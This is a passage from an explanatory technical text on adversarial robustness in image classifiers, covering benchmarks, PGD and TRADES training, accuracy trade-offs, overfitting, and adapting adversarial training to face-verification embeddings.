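*RobustBench* turned the test into a public leaderboard with fixed budgets, so results from different laboratories can be compared. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on four of RobustBench's lists. AutoAttack remains the usual standard, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

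According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open software, the leaderboard excludes models that use randomness or run an optimization loop on each input, because such designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. When the test is fixed, researchers may also build defences that happen to resist it. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and the leaderboard's maintainers invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

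A high rank also reflects robustness to only one perturbation set. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that when 16 models were tested against many kinds of attack at once, their worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. AutoAttack's losses also require a score for each class, which a face verification model does not produce, so researchers studying the robustness of face models have to adapt AutoAttack or use other attacks.

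### A flatter loss

One explanation for the success of PGD training is that it pushes the loss around each image towards flatness by lowering the loss's highest points in the perturbation set. If the loss were linear there, an attacker could raise it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, as with the linear classifier. Keeping that rise below 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, would require an average absolute slope of at most 0.00002 per brightness level at ε = 8.

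A classifier can still be fooled when its loss is flat at the image itself, because the loss can be steep a few brightness levels away. PGD guards against this with its random start and repeated steps.

If a flat loss protects a network, training for flatness directly should also work. An early edition of the leaderboard on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* includes two models trained this way. One, trained to reduce the curvature of the loss, kept 38.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8. The other, trained to keep the loss close to linear around each image, kept 52.81%, while Mądry and colleagues' model kept 44.04%. The three networks have different architectures, so these figures do not rank the methods. But an ordinarily trained network kept 0.00%, so smoothing the loss evidently produces robustness that survives a strong test.

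However, flatness is a fairly shallow explanation, because a network whose loss stays low and flat over the whole perturbation set is robust almost by definition. This leaves open what the network has learned that makes its loss flat.

### Robust and fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that ordinary networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can easily reverse. In the paper, a feature is any function f of the image x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst change in the perturbation set to each image.

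A faint texture, measured as an average over many pixels with values from 0 to 1, might equal +0.02 in pictures of cats and −0.02 in pictures of dogs, which would separate the two perfectly. An attack with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift the average in a cat picture to −0.011, so that the texture indicates a dog. A stronger pattern with values of +0.2 and −0.2 would still be at +0.169 after the same attack. Ordinary training does not favor the stronger pattern, since both predict the label. Adversarial training penalizes use of the faint one because it indicates the wrong class in altered images.

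To test whether fragile features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a random target class for each photograph and altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered photograph with the target class, so a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". A network trained from scratch on this set classified unaltered, correctly labelled test photographs far better than chance.

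Because the targets were random, the new network could not have learned the right labels from the visible content of the pictures. Only the small alterations consistently matched the labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats, and the network learned to use those patterns.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues reconstructed the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained normally on these images, without adversarial examples, was somewhat robust. This suggests that PGD training works partly by selecting features, and that this selection can be transferred to another network through the training data.

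The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer. Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that models with different architectures and training sets can learn the same fragile features, because these features occur in real images and help predict their labels. An alteration that imitates such a feature should fool all of these models. A network that ignores these useful features should also lose some clean accuracy, which fits the eight-point drop on CIFAR-10.

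Preetum Nakkiran raised the main objection in a 2019 article in the journal *Distill*, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed alterations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, then used them to repeat the experiment with the mislabelled training set. This time the new network learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. The alterations exploited quirks of a single network and contained no pattern that predicts the label in real images.

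The two results are compatible, because Ilyas and colleagues showed that some adversarial examples exploit real features, and Nakkiran showed that others do not. Training on the examples that PGD finds would reduce both kinds, but it is not known how many of those examples belong to each. The features account is therefore the best explanation of transfer, but only a partial explanation of robustness. Among newer proposals, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another.

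### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

Later gains came mostly from larger networks and more training images. Every model in the table was tested with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | PGD training |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | More photographs and a larger network |
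| 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million generated images |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | More generated images, better matched to network size |
| 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% | A filter added after training |

The figures up to 2020 come from RobustBench, which also lets readers separate the effect of extra photographs from that of network size. Two models released in October 2020 used the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16. The one trained without extra photographs kept 57.14% accuracy, almost nine points less than the one trained with them.

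CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, and similar ones are in limited supply. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, made it possible to add many more training images. The two leading models in a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024, which Carlini reproduces in *Initial Query*, had each trained on 50 million generated images. The gain made by the 2023 model in the table came from a better generator.

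In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the number of generated images to 300 million and mixed in one real photograph for every seven generated ones. A network trained entirely on generated images still reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, more than the previous year's best model. They also found that earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. With the same training computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images outperformed an earlier one of 267 million.

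The core method had changed little. Bartoldson and colleagues still attacked every training image with ten PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each. One-step training has come closer to the robustness of multi-step PGD training but has not surpassed it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its improved one-step method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on a small network, ResNet-18, and only a multi-step PGD method scored higher.

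The current CIFAR-10 record also builds on an adversarially trained network. *MeanSparse* (2024) inserts a filter before each activation function that replaces values close to their average with that average, so that small disturbances do not pass through. This added about 1.6 points to the previous record. Testing this gain requires adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack, because a filter that blocks small variations also blocks their gradient.

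In July 2026, Bunzel still listed this model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at ε = 8. On ImageNet, the best listed model applies the same filter to a Swin-L transformer and has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at ε = 4. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, so a newer model that nobody submitted to the leaderboard may do better.

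Progress on ImageNet has been at least as large. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that adversarial training had proved difficult at that scale. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested only one ImageNet model at ε = 4. Its accuracy was 63.4% on clean images and 27.6% under attack.

### Whether more scale would close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on datasets of different size and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For data of perfect quality, it reads

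L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are positive constants, so the first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow. E stays however large they become. The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

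Scale alone cannot practically reach even that level. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Training their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method or architecture could change the constants behind it. A smaller study by Debenedetti and colleagues, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), also found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training.

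The 90% ceiling may reflect the test more than the networks. Under AutoAttack, the best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 that it got wrong even without an attack. Three members of the research team tried to label the altered versions of all 2,629. If people would also recognise the images that the network got right, average human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

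With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network, for example by seeing another animal in an image labelled "horse". Such an image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, since a person would no longer judge it correctly. A budget of 8 levels can evidently change what a 32-by-32-pixel photograph depicts, at least when the attack targets a robust network.

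The study used only three judges, all from the team that built the model, so they had a stake in the result. The attack was aimed at the network, so the study does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them. Removing the invalid images also closes only part of the gap between network and human accuracy. On the remaining 9,273 images, which people can still recognise, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, a difference of about 17 points.

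## What it costs in accuracy, data and computing

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared classify between 82% and 94% of unaltered photographs correctly, while Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network reached 95.2% in 2017. Differences in architecture could explain part of the gap, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and still found a substantial loss of accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable.

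### An argument that accuracy must suffer

With few training images, adversarial training can improve clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect most clearly on MNIST, where the altered digits acted as extra training data. The benefit shrank as more real images were added, and eventually the adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones on clean images. Tsipras and colleagues suspected that the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy comes from the data themselves, and they constructed a task in which it provably does.

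Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless because the noise is far larger than the signal of 0.03. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature towards the wrong class. The mean of their average is then −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same budget barely affects the first feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

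Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the budget is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). Here δ is an error rate, not the attacker's change. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%.

The limit exists because the attacker can imitate examples on which an accurate classifier must rely on the weak features. In 5% of ordinary examples, the first feature indicates the wrong class and the weak features indicate the right one. A classifier that errs on 1% of all examples can err on at most a fifth of these, so it follows the weak features in at least 80% of them. In the other 95% of examples, the first feature is right, and the attacker makes the weak features indicate the wrong class. The altered examples look exactly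 like ordinary conflicts from the opposite class, so the classifier again follows the weak features and gets at most 20% of them right, or 19% of the total. If all the errors it makes without an attack fall on ordinary conflicts, the attack also makes it fail on the remaining 5%.

On this task, a small loss of clean accuracy allows a large gain in robustness. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the first feature scores 95% with or without an attack. Ordinary training doesn't produce that second classifier. If the weak features are slightly stronger, with η of at least 0.04 in this example, a support vector machine, which is a standard linear method, ends with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training gives 95% on both. More data would not raise the limit on robust accuracy, because it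 applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

### The reply that real classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020, not the Yang and colleagues who built RobFR) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs are not like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset on the 0 to 255 scale, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

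| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 |

If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate. No change smaller than r can alter its answer, because the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. On CIFAR-10, r would be 27, over three times the budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy and that the trade-off is not inherent.

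The two sides disagree about whether examples of different classes can be arbitrarily close to each other. In Tsipras and colleagues' task they can, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit and the first feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. Yang and colleagues assume that photographs of different classes are always at least some minimum distance apart, which is true of the images they measured.

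However, these measurements are weak evidence about new photographs. Two images count as 54 levels apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. By this measure, a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would also be well separated. Among 50,000 examples with the values above, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, which is over 60 times the budget of 0.06, compared with about 7 times on CIFAR-10. Yet the theorem still limits every classifier's accuracy on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all the images a class could contain, while their measurements cover only finite datasets. The classifier in their proof also depends on all those images, so training may not be able to find it even if it exists.

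Human performance is evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In Bartoldson and colleagues' test, people recognised an estimated 96% of the valid attacked images, although the attack was not aimed at them. However, Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because they ignore fragile features that networks use, in which case human robustness also comes with lower accuracy.

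Recent results suggest that training causes much of the accuracy loss. The leading CIFAR-10 models gained both robust and clean accuracy with more images and larger networks. If the early models had reached a limit like the one in the theorem, a gain in one would have required a loss in the other. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports improving both kinds of accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet by using a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal.

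None of this shows that the last few points of the accuracy penalty will disappear. In July 2026, Bunzel found the penalty even between models with the same architecture, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Whatever its cause, engineers have to decide how much clean accuracy to sacrifice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this choice explicit by dividing the robust error into two parts:

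robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attack within the budget can push across its decision boundary. Under the 20-step PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues used, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 40.3%, for a total of 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, had a higher natural error of 15.1% but a lower boundary error of 28.3%, for a total of 43.4%.

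TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and δ is again the attacker's change. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second term, D measures how far the prediction changes under attack, and 1/λ is the term's weight. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, uses the recommended weight of 6 on CIFAR-10.

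Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 90% on the original photograph and 60% on the altered one. The first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The second term is the divergence, 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23, multiplied by a weight of 6, which gives 1.36. Although the network classifies both photographs correctly, training will mostly push the two predictions to agree. With a weight of 0.1, the second term would be 0.02, and training would mostly push up the 90% probability on the original.

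PGD finds the altered image here too, but by increasing D instead of the loss against the label. Both D and its gradient are zero at the original image, so the attack first adds a little random noise. The second term doesn't use the label, so engineers can also compute it on unlabelled photographs.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 8 |
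|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each point of robust accuracy gained takes away little clean accuracy at first, but more as the weight increases. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by less than two points. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

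### Why robustness needs more data

A task can be learnable from one example but require many examples to learn robustly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes whose examples scatter around opposite centres.

To see why, suppose each example has 10,000 features. Each feature has a true value of +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite value in the other, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 6. Multiplying a single labelled example by its label (+1 or −1) gives the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, the weighted sum favours the right class by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,700, so the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

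Most of each weight is noise, though. The noise largely cancels out on ordinary inputs, so it does little harm there, but an attacker can lower a linear classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is about 48,500, so an attack with ε = 0.25 removes about 12,100, more than the average margin of 10,000. Averaging 100 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 6 to 0.6. The sum then falls to about 10,200, and the same attack removes only about 2,600 from the margin.

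In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do better on this task, apart from a logarithmic factor. Unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' task, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists here, and a learning method can find it with enough data.

Handwritten digits are an easier case because nearly every pixel is either black or white. In a second model, where each feature has only two possible values, a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. This rounding does not work for CIFAR-10 photographs. Schmidt and colleagues' network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but its robust accuracy on the test set was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training set. Its clean test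 accuracy was about 87%, so the failure to generalize mainly affected robustness.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it runs for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust error on the test set reaches a minimum and then rises, while robust error on the training set keeps falling. On CIFAR-10, the minimum came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. Engineers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because the test results keep improving or at least don't get worse.

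| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Plain PGD training with early stopping had a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which also came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress from new loss functions had therefore come from stopping at a good time. Rice and colleagues picked their best checkpoints on the test set, so the lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic.

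They also tried penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but only augmentation with additional unlabelled data improved on early stopping. Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. This supports their claim that poor generalization causes part of the accuracy loss. But on CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 83.5% to 85.2% and slightly lowered its robust accuracy, to 43.1%.

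*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that training against the attack Robey and colleagues recommend, which maximizes a gap between scores instead of cross-entropy, eliminated robust overfitting in its experiments. If other groups confirm this, the mismatch between cross-entropy and actual errors would be a cause of robust overfitting as well as a weakness of PGD.

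### Some classes lose more than others

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. According to *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of about 7% per class, give or take 5 points, and misclassified every image under a PGD attack with ε = 8. PGD training affected the classes very differently.

| Class | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
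| Car | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Average of all classes | 15.5% | 56.4% |
| Cat | 32.8% | 82.4% |

Cats therefore lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar differences between classes across datasets, architectures and training schedules, and attributed them partly to features that some classes share. Cats and dogs, for instance, are easier to confuse than cats and cars.

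The obvious correction is to give the weaker classes more weight in the loss. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, this lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Later methods, reviewed in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), adjust these weights during training or focus on whichever class is currently worst. To improve the worst class, *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) penalizes a property of the confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes each class for each of the others. Robustness studies can at least report results for the worst class beside the average, and *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to measure differences between classes without running attacks or retraining the model.

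### Counting the extra passes

Ordinary training makes one forward pass per image to compute the prediction and one backward pass to compute the gradient for the parameters. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass to compute the gradient for the pixels. Training with k steps therefore takes k + 1 pairs of passes per image, which is eight for the usual seven steps and eleven for the ten steps that Bartoldson and colleagues used.

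Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report timings in *Fast is better than free* that closely match this count. They trained CIFAR-10 networks to 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8. "Free" adversarial training, an earlier shortcut, uses one backward pass to update both the pixels and the parameters, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up.

| Method | Pairs of passes per image | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
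|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" training | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with a random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Seven-step PGD | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |

The six-minute training run was several hundred times faster than Mądry and colleagues' original recipe, which took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a different network, half-precision arithmetic and a better learning rate schedule, which shortened PGD training as well. With those changes applied to both, training with the one-step attack was only 2.8 times as fast as training with PGD.

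One-step training was less effective when training continued past 45% robust accuracy. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, the best one-step network reached 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. On ImageNet, one-step training took 12 hours on four graphics cards and reached 43.4% robust accuracy at ε = 2, about the same as "free" training reached in 52 hours.

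### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues removed the random start, or doubled the step from 8 to 16 levels, robust accuracy under PGD ended at 0.00%. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It can destroy a network's robustness within one epoch, whereas robust overfitting develops gradually.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a collapse at about epoch 23. Accuracy under FGSM, the single-step attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under the stronger PGD attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Until then, the losses found by the two attacks had never differed by more than 5% on average.

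A single step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear across the perturbation set. Training can lower the loss by making it curve, so that a full-sized step lands on a harmless perturbation while others in the set still cause errors. To test for this curvature, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random nearby point. If the loss is linear, the two gradients point the same way and their cosine is 1. This cosine dropped sharply during the collapse.

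Wong and colleagues had suggested that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD example to a corner of the perturbation set, where each pixel changes by exactly 8 levels. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety was not essential. They found that the random start mainly reduces the average change from 8 levels to about 7, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. FGSM with a fixed step of 7 and no randomness reached 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% for FGSM with a random start.

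This also explains why the random start fails at larger budgets. In their experiments, it prevented the collapse up to ε = 9, but robust accuracy was 0% at ε = 10. Stopping training just before the collapse preserves some robustness, but robust accuracy at ε = 16 was only 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps gradients at nearby inputs pointing the same way. In their tests at larger budgets, it prevented the collapse and gave results close to ten-step PGD.

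Newer studies propose other explanations for the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network loses almost all the features that several classes share, and links this loss to robust overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. Here the one-step perturbation would be the trigger, and the network would recognise the attack instead of the object. That would explain why accuracy under FGSM can rise so far above its earlier level.

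*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes several methods that need less computation than multi-step PGD training. Some start each attack from gradients saved earlier in training, some start from a perturbation effective on many images, and others add a penalty to the loss. The paper still treats multi-step PGD training as the standard that these methods try to match.

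## Adapting the training objective from class labels to identity embeddings

PGD training on CIFAR-10 protects a label, and at test time the network meets the same ten classes. A border gate has no such label to protect, because it compares two photographs of travellers who were not in the training data:

accept if ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² < τ

Here f(x) is the embedding of photograph x, r is the photograph used for comparison, and τ is the threshold. A dodging attacker maximizes ‖f(x + δ) − f(r)‖² over the changes δ in the perturbation set S, and an impersonator minimizes it. Engineers know neither r nor the final τ during training, so they need an inner problem that stands in for both attacks and uses only the people in the training set.

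### How far an attacker has to turn an embedding

Embeddings of length one lie on a sphere, so an attack can only change their direction. Two embeddings at an angle θ have a squared distance of 2 − 2cos θ. ArcFace-IR, one of the models in the RobFR benchmark of Yang and colleagues, accepts two photographs as a match if the squared distance between their embeddings is below 1.445, which corresponds to a cosine above about 0.28, or an angle below about 74°.

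| Pair | Angle before the attack | Attacker's goal | Shortest turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, cosine 0.6 | 53° | Dodging: more than 74° | 21° |
| Two strangers, cosine 0 | 90° | Impersonation: less than 74° | 16° |

An embedding that has turned 16° is at a squared distance of only 0.08 from its original position, so the altered photograph still easily matches the original while also matching a stranger.

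The attacker has to turn the embedding in the right direction, though. If it turns at right angles to the direct route, dodging takes about 62° instead of 21°, and the impersonation fails however far it turns. A random direction in 512 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given route, so an attacker needs the gradient to find a good one.

Rotating one embedding by an angle ρ changes its angle to any other embedding by at most ρ. If every perturbation in S rotates an embedding by less than 16°, both attacks in the table fail. A bound on rotation therefore protects both decisions, whoever the victim is.

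The bound protects a pair only if the pair's original angle is on the correct side of the threshold by more than ρ, so two photographs of one person whose embeddings are 70° apart can stop matching after a rotation of just over 4°. A network that gives every image the same embedding has zero rotation but accepts everybody, so training has to keep different people's embeddings apart while it limits the rotation.

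### Raising the loss of the training classifier

The simplest adaptation keeps the labels of the training set. Yang and colleagues write it as

min over ω, W of the average over i of [ max over δ in S of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ, W) ]

where ω stands for the network's parameters, yᵢ is the person in photograph i, and W contains one direction in the embedding space for each training person. This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with people as classes. The attack turns an embedding away from its own person's direction and towards those of other people. For their benchmark, Yang and colleagues trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of celebrity photographs, with ε = 8 and nine PGD steps of one brightness level each.

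The loss L can be ordinary cross-entropy or a margin loss. With ArcFace it is

L = −ln [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_k) ) ]

where θ_y is the angle to the correct person's direction, the sum runs over the angles θ_k to everyone else's, m is the margin and s is a scale factor.

This method attacks one image at a time and needs little new code, but its loss measures the angles between a photograph and the training people's directions, while a gate measures the angle between two photographs. Common settings for CASIA-WebFace, which has 10,575 people, are a scale of 64 and a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°. With these settings, an altered photograph that is 40° from its own person's direction and at right angles to all the others has a loss of less than a millionth, so training on it barely changes the classifier. But two such photographs of the same person, on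 opposite sides of that direction, would be 80° apart, and ArcFace-IR's threshold would reject them as different people.

A low loss under attack therefore does not guarantee a small rotation, though real training may well group the photographs more tightly than in the example. Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, suggest more generally that adversarial training on labels may not suit open-set face recognition, where the training set can contain millions of people. They offer this as motivation for their own method and do not prove it. Yang and colleagues, however, found that label-based training made face models more robust.

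### Moving the embedding itself

Another inner problem targets rotation directly:

max over δ in S of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The attack moves the embedding as far as possible from its original position, in any direction, and requires no label. As in TRADES, the gradient is zero at the unaltered image, so the attack starts by adding a little random noise to the image.

Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, describe one way to train with this attack. Metric learning is the general task of training a network so that distances between its embeddings reflect similarity, and face recognition is one application. They minimize the average of

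ordinary metric loss + λ · max over δ in S of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The ordinary loss is essential, because the penalty alone would be lowest if all embeddings were identical.

Engineers can also feed the displaced images into the ordinary loss in place of the originals. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried this on image search, which ranks images by the distance between their embeddings. Training converged slowly, and the networks did poorly on unaltered images. They explain that the attack may move an image into the cluster of an unrelated class, where the gradient of the loss can point the wrong way. The attack can also accidentally turn a difficult example into an easy one, from which the network learns nothing. They note that directly penalizing the displacement avoids both problems.

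The attack can instead use another photograph p of the same person and maximize ‖f(x + δ) − f(p)‖². This is the dodging attack, and it has a useful gradient from the start. However, training against it does little to prevent impersonation. Suppose the embeddings of x and p are 53° apart and a stranger's embedding is at right angles to both. Turning the embedding of x by 30° towards the stranger's increases its angle to that of p only to 59°, so training against dodging would hardly penalize the turn. The same turn brings it to 60° from the stranger's embedding, well inside the 74° threshold.

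### Attacking a triplet

A triplet loss covers dodging and impersonation in one formula. It takes an anchor a, a positive p that shows the same person, and a negative n that shows somebody else:

L = max(0, β + d(a, p) − d(a, n))

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and β is a margin. The loss is zero when the negative is at least β farther from the anchor than the positive is. An attack can raise the loss by increasing the distance between the anchor and the positive, as in dodging, or by reducing the distance between the anchor and the negative, as in impersonation.

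Min-max training is harder to apply to this loss than to a classifier's. A classifier's loss on one image does not depend on the other images, so PGD can attack each separately. In metric learning, each image belongs to many pairs or triplets, and the perturbation that most increases the loss for one may not do so for another. Panum and colleagues point out that optimizing all the perturbations jointly would mean attacking the entire dataset at once. They instead solve a separate inner maximization for each pair or triplet, perturbing only one of its images.

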